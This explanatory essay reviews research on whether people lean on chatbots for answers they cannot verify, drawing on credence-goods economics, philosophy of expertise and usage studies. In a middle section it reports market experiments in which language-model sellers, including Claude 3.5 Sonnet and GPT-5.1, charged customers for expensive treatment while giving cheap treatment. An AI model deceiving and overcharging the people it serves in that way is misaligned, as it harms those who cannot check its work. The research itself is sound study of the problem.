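# Reliance on chatbots for answers that users cannot check

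## What it means to be unable to check an answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions in ordinary language, using large language models that have learned from vast amounts of text. People use them to draft letters and fix code. They also ask about symptoms, contract clauses and debts, and many of them could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. A common worry is that people rely on chatbots most heavily in these cases. Whether they do is an open question, and it is hard to answer because the worry doesn't distinguish between what people ask, what they believe and what they go on to do. The worry also depends on the idea of being unable to check an answer, which needs explaining.

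Suppose a pharmacist and a lay user both ask a chatbot whether someone on ramipril, a blood-pressure medicine, can also take potassium tablets, and both are told that the combination is no problem. (A lay user is anyone without training in the subject of the question, so a tax lawyer is a lay user here.) The pharmacist spots the mistake, knowing that the two together can raise blood potassium too much, and can look the pair up if in doubt. The lay user sees a fluent sentence with nothing visibly wrong in it. The mistake is realistic. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) lists a failure to consider this interaction among the errors in answers that physicians had written at a German drug information centre.

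Verifiability is how easily a particular person can find out whether a particular answer is right, so it depends on both the person and the question. The blog post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, which is about how AI systems learn, instead treats it as a property of the task. For example, a sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. That works for sudoku because nearly everyone can check one. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) examines whether the justification that comes with an answer helps a user judge if the answer is correct. Neither approach is enough for the ramipril question, because the task and the text are the same for both askers but only one of them can tell whether the answer is right.

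Trained physicians can disagree considerably about how many of a chatbot's answers are wrong. Krichevsky and colleagues gave three physicians the same 70 answers from ChatGPT to real queries, more than half of which involved drug interactions. A specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years of experience found factual errors in 39 of the answers, a resident with one year of experience found them in 32, and a resident with four years found them in 23. The counts did not rise steadily with experience, which is unsurprising with only one reader at each level. There was also no answer key, so the specialist's count may not be the true one. The study used ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date, and its error rate is no guide to current systems.

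In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT in delivering patient instructions for medications* (Abanmy, Al-Ghreimil and colleagues, 2025), four pharmacy experts and 33 pharmacy interns judged ChatGPT's instructions for three medicines, with a standard reference text alongside. The interns tended to give higher marks than the experts for correctness and completeness. One expert found wrong dosing frequencies in some versions of the instructions for tirzepatide, a weekly injection. The interns, who between them read every version, listed no incorrect passage for that drug. The other three experts did not object either, so even expertise and a reference text do not guarantee that a reader will notice an error.

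In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed members of the public answers to questions from a telemedicine site, including one about taking medical marijuana with two blood-pressure drugs. Four physicians had graded the AI answers beforehand. Participants rated the answers in the low-accuracy group about as valid and trustworthy as answers from doctors, though that group mixed false answers with many that the physicians had marked "maybe". But in *But it sounded confident*, an experiment with symptom scenarios, participants often, though not always, recognised inaccurate chatbot advice as incorrect. The ability to check an answer is a matter of degree, and a person with no medical training may still know enough about fevers to suspect that advice about one is wrong.

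### Four reasons an answer goes unchecked

The LessWrong forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. The criticism is fair, because at least four different obstacles can keep a user from checking an answer, and they call for different remedies.

The lay user with the ramipril question lacks the knowledge to check the answer. An explanation from the chatbot may not help, because judging it would require the same knowledge. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an AI system's explanations are useful only insofar as they let a person verify its answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

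In other cases the user could check the answer, but doing so would take too much time, money or effort. Anyone who can add can check the sum of two 900-digit numbers, but checking it takes as long as working it out. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a count in which 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking, and nobody will look up all of those. People presumably weigh the effort of checking against the harm a mistake could do, an idea with a body of theory behind it.

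Lacking the time to check an answer is different from lacking the knowledge, though the border is blurry. A lay user could make up for missing knowledge with time and effort, by studying pharmacology or, more sensibly, ringing a pharmacist. The distinction is still useful because a link to a pharmacology paper solves the problem for someone short of time but does almost nothing for someone who cannot understand the paper.

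Some answers can be checked only later, or never. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a second to propose but would take years to test for whether it benefits people in general. Errors on the side of caution are especially hard to notice. In one of the answers that Krichevsky and colleagues collected, ChatGPT wrongly described tazobactam as a sedative and so suggested that it might interact with the painkiller hydromorphone. A doctor who believed this might avoid a combination that is normally unproblematic, and nothing that happened to the patient afterwards would reveal the mistake.

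Some questions have no settled answer. A user might ask why their landlord has stopped answering letters. The landlord may know, but the user has no way to find out, and even the landlord may not fully understand their own motives. A user might also ask whether it is wrong to move a parent into a care home against their wishes, and people disagree about whether that question has a factual answer at all. Such questions are hard to use in experiments, which need an answer key. Yazan and colleagues used six factual questions with definite answers, including which country has the most forest per head. Even that answer changed, from Suriname during the experiment to Guyana soon after.

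### Asking, trusting, relying and checking

A person can ask a chatbot a question without believing the reply, and can believe the reply without acting on it. Asking is just sending the question. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the chatbot will serve one's purpose when one cannot be sure of it. Reliance is behaviour, either acting on an answer or adopting it as one's own. Checking is any attempt to find out whether the answer is right, from opening a source to phoning a friend who is a nurse. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their output, also distinguishes trust from reliance and concludes that each needs its own measure, since researchers can observe behaviour directly but not attitudes.

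Overreliance is adopting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes two ways of counting overreliance. They differ when the user already held the wrong answer, as when the lay user already thought that ramipril and potassium can safely be taken together and the chatbot agrees. The older way counts this as overreliance because the user ends up with the chatbot's wrong answer. A newer way leaves it out because the chatbot didn't change the user's answer. To distinguish this case from one where the chatbot did change the answer, an experimenter has to ask for the participant's own answer first, as most of the 22 studies do.

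One survey question about trust is not enough to infer the other three, because the four have different causes and so can change separately. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who said they trusted teaching assistants more than AI but relied on AI more. One called AI terrible at mathematics and used it anyway, because nothing else was available at two in the morning. Eight people from one field cannot show how common this is, but they show that it happens, and the reasons they gave (availability, privacy, no fear of looking stupid) have nothing to do with whether the answers are right.

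Trust in chatbots also seems to have little relation to whether people check their answers. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students and frequent chatbot users, and found a correlation of .01 between general trust in chatbot answers and saying that one double-checks before acting. A weak link is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval ran from −.15 to +.17 and each attitude was measured with a single survey item, which tends to make associations harder to detect. A strong tendency for people with more trust to check less would probably have shown up.

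Records of conversations have a different limitation, which is that they don't show what users do outside the chat. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, classified what users wrote after nearly half a million chatbot answers. Their "accepting" category covers any user who continues without visibly questioning the answer, including one who has just looked it up in another browser tab and one who later ignores the advice. Researchers could survey such users, but would then have to rely on what they reported. In a study by Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, some participants said that they always verified the output but also admitted to using the chatbot's summaries uncritically.

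### Three claims inside one hypothesis

"People rely on chatbots most for what they cannot check" can mean at least three things.

1. **The share claim.** Questions whose answers the asker cannot easily check make up most of what people use chatbots for.
2. **The adoption claim.** A person adopts a given answer more readily when unable to judge it.
3. **The checking claim.** People check such answers less often than answers they are able to judge.

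Any of these could be true without the others. People might use chatbots mostly to rewrite emails, which they can judge by reading them, but occasionally take medication based on a chatbot's answer without checking it. Or most questions might have answers that are hard to check, and users might be very suspicious of those answers.

Testing a claim about what share of chatbot use involves answers users cannot check requires a broad sample of conversations and some knowledge of who was asking. Information about the users is harder to get, because a log that contains a question about ramipril usually doesn't show whether a pharmacist typed it. Classifying all medical questions as uncheckable would miscount those from pharmacists, who can check the answers, and those from lay users who could find the answer printed on the medicine box. The result also depends on whether one counts messages, conversations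 or people, since a few heavy users can account for much of a log.

To test the adoption claim, researchers need to show the same answers to people who differ in their ability to judge them, and record what they do with them. The answers need to include both right and wrong ones, because people who miss more errors can adopt more answers without being more willing to defer. Suppose a pharmacist and a lay user see ten answers, five of them wrong, and each adopts every answer in which they notice no error. The pharmacist notices four of the five errors and adopts six answers, while the lay user notices one and adopts nine. The whole gap comes from missed errors. If inability to judge makes people more willing to defer, the effect should appear in the right answers as well. If it makes them cautious, they will turn down right answers that the pharmacist accepts.

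Yazan and colleagues showed each of 199 participants three right and three wrong chatbot answers, and randomly chose which questions got wrong answers. They did not, however, assign participants to be more or less able to judge the answers. Comparisons between experts and lay users are also rare in this literature. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used novices.

Testing the checking claim requires a record of users' checks, including those made outside the chat. Yazan and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that logged the pages they visited. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) combined interaction logs with participants' own reports of the sources they had used, so the two can be compared. Stakes are the main confounder. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said that high-stakes subjects prompt them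 to double-check. Health questions are often both high-stakes and hard to check, so the stakes could increase checking while the difficulty reduces it. A study that compared health with trivia would measure only the net effect. It is also unclear whether difficulty reduces checking. One participant in the study by Ryser and colleagues reported being more likely to verify an answer the less they could judge it from their own knowledge, the opposite of what the checking claim predicts.

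### Ratings and stated confidence

Answers that users cannot check are also a problem for developers, because they train chatbots partly on people's ratings. A rater compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or a user clicks thumbs-up. The developer uses many such judgments to train a preference model, a second model that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. The chatbot then writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. If raters overlook the ramipril error, their ratings don't teach the preference model to score it lower. Experiments can test how far this distorts models.

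Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about medicines and attaches "90% sure" to each. If about 90 are right, it is well calibrated at that level; if 70 are right, it is overconfident. A lay user can learn from a calibrated figure how often answers of this kind are wrong, but not which ones. Calibration can be measured only if someone can mark the answers, so it cannot be measured for the questions about the landlord's motives or the care home.

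## Why theory expects reliance where checking is hard

Someone who knows that a chatbot gets one tax question in ten wrong still has to decide whether to check the answer on the screen. Call the probability of a wrong answer p, the loss from acting on one L, and the cost of checking c. Checking helps only if it turns up the mistake, so the detection rate matters too: d is the probability that a person who looks at a wrong answer notices that it is wrong. If catching an error saves the whole loss, checking pays only when

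p × d × L > c

Suppose an accountant and a lay user ask a chatbot the same question. The chance that the answer is wrong, p, is 0.1, and acting on a wrong answer would cost either of them £200. The accountant knows where to look and can catch nine errors in ten with £2 worth of time. Checking saves an expected 0.1 × 0.9 × £200, or £18, so the accountant checks. The lay user would spend £15 worth of time and catch only one error in five, for an expected saving of £4, and so doesn't check.

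Now suppose that without the chatbot each of them would guess, and that the accountant would guess wrong 5% of the time and the lay user 50%. The expected cost of each option, including time spent checking, is then:

| | Accountant | Lay user |
|---|---|---|
| Guess unaided | £10 | £100 |
| Follow the chatbot without checking | £20 | £20 |
| Follow the chatbot after checking | £4 | £31 |

The chatbot saves the accountant £6, but only because the accountant checks its answers, since unchecked answers are wrong twice as often as the accountant's own guesses. It saves the lay user £80, and checking would reduce that saving. Reliance can therefore be concentrated where checking fails, even if everyone behaves sensibly.

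How sensible reliance is depends on the alternatives and the stakes. A tax helpline that is wrong 2% of the time and costs £10 in waiting time would cut the lay user's expected cost to £14, so the lay user should ring it. With the same p, c and d, the accountant should check anything worth more than about £22, and the lay user anything worth more than £750. But a lay user who checks a £1,000 question still misses four errors in five, so extra checking on important questions may not give much extra protection. Checking can also do harm, because 90 of every 100 answers are right, and a lay user who wrongly rejects one right answer in ten will reject nine right answers while catching two wrong ones.

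All this assumes that people roughly know the four numbers. Most lay users have no good way to estimate p or their own d, and only experiments can show how often they accept wrong answers.

### Credence goods

Economists have long studied a similar problem in markets for repairs and medical treatment. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Economists had already distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge once they have tried them. Chatbot answers can be any of the three. A user can judge a birthday poem by reading it and a recipe after cooking it, but may never find out whether a warning against taking two medicines together was necessary.

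Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, restate the theory with two conditions. The customer lacks the expertise to judge what is needed, and getting the diagnosis and the repair from the same seller is cheaper. A motorist whose car runs again knows that the repair was sufficient but not whether it was necessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish undertreatment (too little to solve the problem), overtreatment (more than the problem needs) and overcharging (billing for work not done). They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Overtreatment of people who cannot check would explain the difference, although doctors' families may also differ in health or in their attitude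 to surgery.

Reputation normally disciplines sellers because unhappy customers leave and warn others. But a customer sold unnecessary repairs still has a working car, so they don't complain. Similarly, if the lay user with the tax questions checked 100 answers, ten of them wrong, they would find two of the errors, while the accountant would find nine. The lay user might then tell friends that the chatbot was 98% accurate. If a company halved its chatbot's error rate, this user would find one error in 100 answers instead of two, which would give them little reason to switch.

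Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested reputation in an experiment with 936 participants, who played buyers and sellers. They varied whether sellers had to solve the buyer's problem (liability), whether sellers had to charge for the treatment they had given, whether buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and whether buyers could choose between sellers (competition). Liability was crucial to how well the market worked, while being able to recognise sellers made little difference. Competition lowered prices, but without liability sellers still often gave too little treatment. They also discuss an earlier experiment on experience goods, in which reputation did help. Buyers in the 2011 experiment knew only their own history with a seller, so it did not test public reviews. Chiu and Karni note that Darby and Karni thought a long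 relationship with a client could restrain a seller.

Prices can also reveal a seller's motives. If a small repair costs a garage £20 and a big one £60, prices of £30 and £70 earn it £10 either way, so it has no reason to recommend the wrong one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition pushes sellers towards honest pricing under certain conditions, including that customers can see which treatment they got or that sellers are liable. The theory requires customers to know the seller's costs. *Why Don’t People Trust Experts?* extends the model to customers who don't, and sellers then mistreat customers in a wide range of markets. A chatbot user who pays a flat monthly fee, or nothing, can learn even less about the provider's motives from the price.

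The analogy between garages and chatbots is limited because a garage profits from recommending an unnecessary repair, while a chatbot usually doesn't carry out the repair. Someone who distrusts a garage might reasonably ask a chatbot whether the part needs replacing. The theory gives more reason to expect that a chatbot's accuracy will go unrewarded than that the chatbot will be dishonest.

### Language models as sellers

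Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put a language model into a market of this kind. Four sellers compete for four customers. Each customer has either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. A solution is worth 10 points to the customer. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 points and solves both problems, while the cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. Customers see the sellers' prices and either pick a seller or leave with 1.6 points. Sellers always diagnose the problem correctly, so customers have to worry about dishonesty but not mistakes.

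Erlei recruited people online to play the customers. Some faced human sellers, and others faced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model instructed to maximise the earnings of the person it played for. With no rules to protect them, 66% of customers approached a human seller but only 44–50% approached the model, depending on what data Erlei had given it. Their distrust was justified, because the model always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Groups of four customers facing the model averaged between −0.8 and 3.6 points, but would have had 6.4 if all four had walked away. Under liability, customers approached both kinds of seller about equally often (77–78%).

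In another condition, sellers had to charge for the treatment they gave. One version of the model, which had data from the games between humans, set prices of 4 and 8, which made the profit on both treatments equal. Customers approached it about as often as human sellers (66% against 67%). It then gave everyone the cheap treatment, although it gained nothing by doing so. Equal profits are a fairly good sign of honesty in human sellers, most of whom were honest in this experiment, but the same sign misled customers about the model.

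In a further experiment with 610 customers, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal. With no other rules in place, 80% of customers approached a seller when they could see the goal, compared with 66% when they couldn't. When the goal was visible, the share of sellers who told the model to maximise their own profit fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who told it to maximise the joint earnings of seller and customer rose from 20% to 58%.

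These results count somewhat against the adoption claim, since people were warier of the model where they had least protection. But they were wary of its incentives, whereas a person asking about blood-pressure tablets has more reason to worry about a mistake. The participants also had to pass a comprehension test that screened out around 60% of those who started, so they probably understood the seller's incentives better than most people understand a chatbot's.

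The problem persists in newer models. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both sellers and customers in the market for up to 16 rounds. The sellers kept cheating unless instructed to care about the customer's earnings as well. Letting customers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had only small and inconsistent effects on honesty.

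### How a novice can choose an expert

Philosophers have asked whether someone who cannot judge an answer can still have good reason to believe it. In a 1985 paper on epistemic dependence (relying on other people for reasons one lacks), John Hardwig argued that a lay person's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, accepts that lay people usually lack the expert's reasons, but points out that they can still have reasons to think the expert has good ones. He imagines a novice choosing between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use. Some of these apply to chatbots better than others.

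A novice can judge two experts partly by how they argue. Many of their premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true, but anyone can notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a possible sign of expertise, but warns that practised debaters can produce them without knowing more. Speed and fluency are almost useless for judging a chatbot, because it can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. A user could paste in a doctor's objection and see whether the chatbot has a reply, but a reply that misses the point may look to a novice just like a good one.

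Agreement from other experts counts only so far as they are independent. Goldman shows this using Bayes' rule. When experts X and Y both believe a claim, the odds that it is true go up by a factor of

(P(X believes it, if true) ÷ P(X believes it, if false)) × (P(Y agrees with X, if true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if false))

If Y follows X regardless of the truth, the second ratio is 1 and Y adds no evidence. Suppose two chatbots are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the user starts out thinking "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A "yes" from the first chatbot raises the probability that the answer is "yes" to 90%. A second "yes" raises it to almost 99% if the chatbots are independent, but leaves it at 90% if the second always makes the same mistakes as the first. Chatbots that learned from much the same text are unlikely to be fully independent. Asking one chatbot twice is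 closer to Goldman's example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes.

Credentials are also a kind of agreement, since the people who grant a medical licence vouch for what its holder knows. A chatbot's closest equivalent is an exam score. A person who passes a medical exam can usually tell when a case is beyond them, even if the exam never tested that. It is riskier to assume the same of a chatbot with the same score.

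Experts' interests can distort their judgement even when they don't lie. Goldman cites a review of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Unlike a surgeon, a chatbot earns no fee for recommending an operation. But the company behind it may still gain from advertising or from answers that please people, and users cannot easily tell whether that has affected a particular answer. Customers in Erlei's experiment made good use of information about the seller's goal, but the experiment guaranteed that the information was true. Erlei expects that without regulation, people would mostly dismiss such disclosures as empty claims.

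Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. A claim that only specialists can assess today may be one that anyone can assess later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but everyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right probably has expertise. Chatbot users collect similar evidence whenever a recipe works or a spreadsheet formula runs, but only on questions they can check, and a chatbot that is good at spreadsheets may be bad at drug interactions. Researchers can test a chatbot on thousands of questions with known answers, far more than a doctor would agree to answer, so a chatbot's record could end up better documented than a doctor's. Users still couldn't tell from an average score whether a particular answer is right.

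### The opposing prediction

People may mostly use chatbots for work they can check much faster than they can produce, even if it is reasonable to rely on answers they cannot check. A solicitor, for example, may need two hours to draft a letter but only five minutes to read through a draft. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes scientists who hand over literature searches, coding and drafting to AI systems but do the judging themselves. The article is a perspective piece and has no data on how common this is.

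A small change to the tax example supports this prediction. The lay user saved £80 because their own guesses were so bad, not because the answer was hard to check. Now the same person needs a spreadsheet formula, which they would also get wrong half the time unaided, and each error would again cost £200. Trying the chatbot's formula on a few rows with known totals costs £2 and catches nine errors in ten. The expected cost, including the check, falls from £100 unaided to £4 with the chatbot, a saving of £96. When people are equally bad at answering two questions, the chatbot is therefore worth more on the one they can check.

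People may also delegate because mistakes hardly matter. Feng and Liu discuss "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes a program in plain English and accepts the AI's code without reading it. Andrej Karpathy, who coined the term, meant it for throwaway prototypes, where L is small and even an easy check may not be worthwhile.

The two predictions conflict over the share claim, but both are compatible with the checking claim. Conversation records alone could not settle the conflict, even if they showed who was asking. Suppose 20% of a person's questions to a chatbot have answers they cannot check. That share is high if such questions make up 5% of everything the person wants to know, but low if they make up half. A diary study could supply the missing figure. Participants would record every question they wanted answered in a week and whether they took it to a chatbot, a professional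 or nobody. They would also note how well they could have answered it themselves, how they could have checked the answer and what they did with it. Researchers could then compare questions that were equally hard to answer but not equally hard to check. More frequent use of chatbots for the hard-to-check questions would support the original hypothesis, and less frequent use would support the opposing one.

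An experiment could give a random half of participants access to a pharmacist who will say whether a proposed answer is right but won't supply one. This makes answers easier to check but no easier to produce. If those participants use the chatbot more than the others, the difficulty of checking must have been discouraging use. The experimenters would need to count questions asked and answers adopted separately, because participants with a pharmacist might ask the chatbot more often and also reject more of its answers.

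## What records of real conversations show

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of one million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A language model then picked out about 38,000 of these (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

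Health guidance accounted for about 1.6% of all the conversations, and money guidance for less than 1%. These figures are lower than the total share of conversations about each subject because Anthropic left out requests for general information. "Should I stop taking my potassium tablets?" would count as guidance, while "Does potassium interact with ramipril?" probably wouldn't, though a lay user would find both answers equally hard to check.

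*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, found 117,544 in which Claude was teaching the user something. Health and lifestyle accounted for 18% of those, or more than 8% of the full sample. How many of these conversations were medical is unclear, since "lifestyle" presumably also covers things like exercise routines.

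### Shares by subject

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) counted the subjects of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. They compared these with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing what they typed. The table shows six of the 30 subjects they distinguished. Occasional users were active on up to 10 days, and frequent users on 26 or more.

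| Subject | Copilot, occasional users | Copilot, frequent users | WildChat, occasional users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Law and politics | 3.4% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Business and finance | 9.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |

Each user counts equally within a group, however much they wrote, so the figures describe people's habits rather than total traffic.

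The subjects people ask about give little support to the claim that hard-to-check questions make up most chatbot use, though they can't settle it. Health, law and business together make up 19% of conversations for occasional Copilot users, 21% for frequent ones and 15% for occasional WildChat users. Even if nobody who asked about these subjects could check the answer, those conversations would fall well short of a majority. Other subjects add some hard-to-check questions. Translation, for example, accounts for about 3% of occasional Copilot use, and a person who can't read the target language can't judge the result. But "law and politics" also includes arguments about elections, and some of the business questions must come from people who know the business.

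WildChat is a poor guide to what the public asks. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users most resemble the heaviest users of Copilot, and that 39% of the full collection comes from repeated prompt templates. The most common template, about 6% of the collection, sets up a playful character for a chat group in the gaming app Blockman Go. Most of the templated prompts appear late in the collection, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024.

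Usage also shifts quickly. Over the six months of Copilot data, simple factual lookups fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6% to 12%. Most of the shift came from new users who behaved differently, as individual users barely changed their habits. More recently, Anthropic's economic research describes coding moving from the Claude website into more automated workflows. If that continues, chat records will include less coding, which people can test by running it, and the share of hard-to-check questions will seem to grow even if nobody asks more of them.

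### How much is at stake

The guidance study also rated how serious the consequences of bad advice could be. According to ThePrint's news report on the findings, *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), the stakes were high or extremely high in 94% of conversations about legal matters, 82% about parenting, 81% about health and 80% about money. Anthropic's examples of high-stakes questions include medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt.

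Shao and colleagues also rated stakes, but health ranked near the bottom. On their scale from 0 (no lasting consequences) to 3 (irreversible or severe), legal and financial conversations averaged 2.14, software development 1.37, and personal health and lifestyle 1.19. This is partly because they gave weight to whether other people would see or feel the results. By that criterion, a contract scores higher than a private question about one's own medication, even if a mistake could put the person in hospital. Their health category also includes everyday lifestyle questions, whereas the guidance study covered only people deciding what to do.

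Anthropic (2026) summarised the Stanford results as showing that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of conversations. The underlying figure is 56% of "assessable" conversations, and 34% of all conversations contained no task to rate. If the 56% excludes those, as the word "assessable" suggests, consequential tasks appeared in about 37% of all conversations. That is still a large share, and it is evidence that people also use chatbots for tasks where mistakes matter.

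The ratings describe the loss from a wrong answer, not the chance that the user would notice the error, so users may be able to check the answers to some high-stakes questions.

Claude warned people about its limits in 47% of guidance conversations overall and 72% of those with very high stakes, according to ThePrint. In one example, Claude told a user that it was not a certified financial adviser and suggested verifying investment information with a professional. Such a warning may be the only sign a lay user gets that an answer needs checking. But it is of limited use to someone who has no professional to ask, and Anthropic found that some people told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford one.

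Anthropic doesn't say how many people were in that position, but it does report that 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The true figure is probably higher, since people don't have to tell a chatbot where else they have looked for help. It also matters which source they used, because a relative without medical training may only be able to say that an answer about medication sounds right, whereas a nurse could check it.

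### Where conversations could mislead people

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a more specific kind of harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations. It defined "disempowerment potential" as the risk that a conversation leads someone to form distorted beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle or about health and wellness than in technical ones.

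In some of the relationship conversations, Claude called a person "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account. In others, users kept asking what to write to a romantic interest and apparently sent Claude's messages word for word. Some later regretted it and said the messages hadn't been them. Answers about another person's character or intentions are very hard to check. Yet users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation.

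Disempowerment potential is concentrated in personal subjects partly because of how it is defined. A conversation about a broken spreadsheet could still leave someone with a false belief, but it rarely calls for a value judgement, so it has fewer ways to meet the definition. Disempowerment potential also differs from overreliance. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as a problem in itself, and a patient who follows correct advice without being able to judge it ends up with a true belief. In most cases, the ratings also don't show whether the user believed what Claude wrote. The results indicate where blind reliance could do particular damage, but not where it is most common.

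### What users do with an answer

People seem to work more on an answer within the chat when the stakes are higher. Shao and colleagues found that users took Claude's output without changes in 21% of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13% of the highest-stakes ones. The average conversation length rose from 6.5 turns at the lowest stakes to 12.4 at the highest. Users may have edited the output after the conversation ended, so the real rates of unmodified use are probably lower.

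The trend does not continue into the highest of the four tiers. There, users mainly reworked the output in 52% of conversations, down from 60% in the tier below, and mainly asked for explanations in 21%, up from 11%. Shao and colleagues describe this in their results as users scrutinising the output closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion they worry that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. Which interpretation is right depends on whether the user can judge the explanation. Someone who asks what a clause in a contract means may realise that Claude has misread it, or may come away with a clearer explanation of the same misreading.

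They also measured who was in charge of the work. Claude did most or all of it in 59% of conversations about making slide decks and 53% of those about converting documents between formats, but in under 5% of those about personal medical guidance. This fits the prediction that people hand over work they can check quickly, since anyone can look through a slide deck. But people can be in charge of a conversation without being able to judge the answers, and a patient who asks ten questions and believes every answer could well be counted as in charge.

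People also object more in some subjects than in others. Anthropic found that users pushed back in 21% of guidance conversations about relationships, compared with 15% on average in other areas. ThePrint puts the figure for parenting at 7.9%. Conversation length may explain the gap between relationships and parenting, since the relationship conversations averaged 22 turns and the parenting ones fewer than 7. If each conversation with any pushback contained one objection, both subjects had roughly one objection per hundred turns. But arguing with a chatbot makes a conversation longer, so adjusting for length could hide a real difference. Such a difference would fit the claim that people object more when they can check the answers, because people know things about their own partner that Claude doesn't, while a new parent may know very little about infant fevers.

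Biswas and Lin looked at individual replies instead. When an answer contained something checkable and the user responded to it, the user asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, they then picked out the tenth in which users questioned answers at the highest rate. That group included 14% of the technical help conversations, 12% of the information-seeking conversations and 5% of the writing conversations.

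Technical answers are often easy to test, so this pattern is also consistent with people checking most where they can, but it would appear even if people tried out every answer they got. Wrong code produces an error message, which the user pastes back into the chat, while wrong advice about a tenancy may cause no visible problem for months. Writing is easy to judge by reading but has the lowest rate of the three, perhaps because a cover letter contains few facts to dispute.

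Even when users did ask for support, they were asking the same system that had given the answer, so "Are you sure?" was a weak check. A link to a source would have been more useful, but few answers had one. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of answers and a web address in 1.3%. Their method overcounts appeals to authority, and about 21% is a better estimate. The released records may also lack links that users saw.

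Users seem to question finished products less. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with several exchanges each, from one week in January 2026. In about 12% of them, Claude produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a program, a document or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were more likely to spell out their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and to specify a format (14.5 points). But they were less likely to point out missing context (5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1 points).

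The study offers several explanations. Users may see no reason to question polished work because it seems finished. Accuracy may matter less in these tasks, as it does when designing a screen rather than writing a legal analysis. Or users may check elsewhere, by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague. Only the first explanation implies carelessness, and the published comparison doesn't distinguish it from the others because it groups programs with documents. Separate counts would help. If fact-checking fell only for programs, checking elsewhere would become the more likely explanation, while a similar fall for legal letters would be more worrying.

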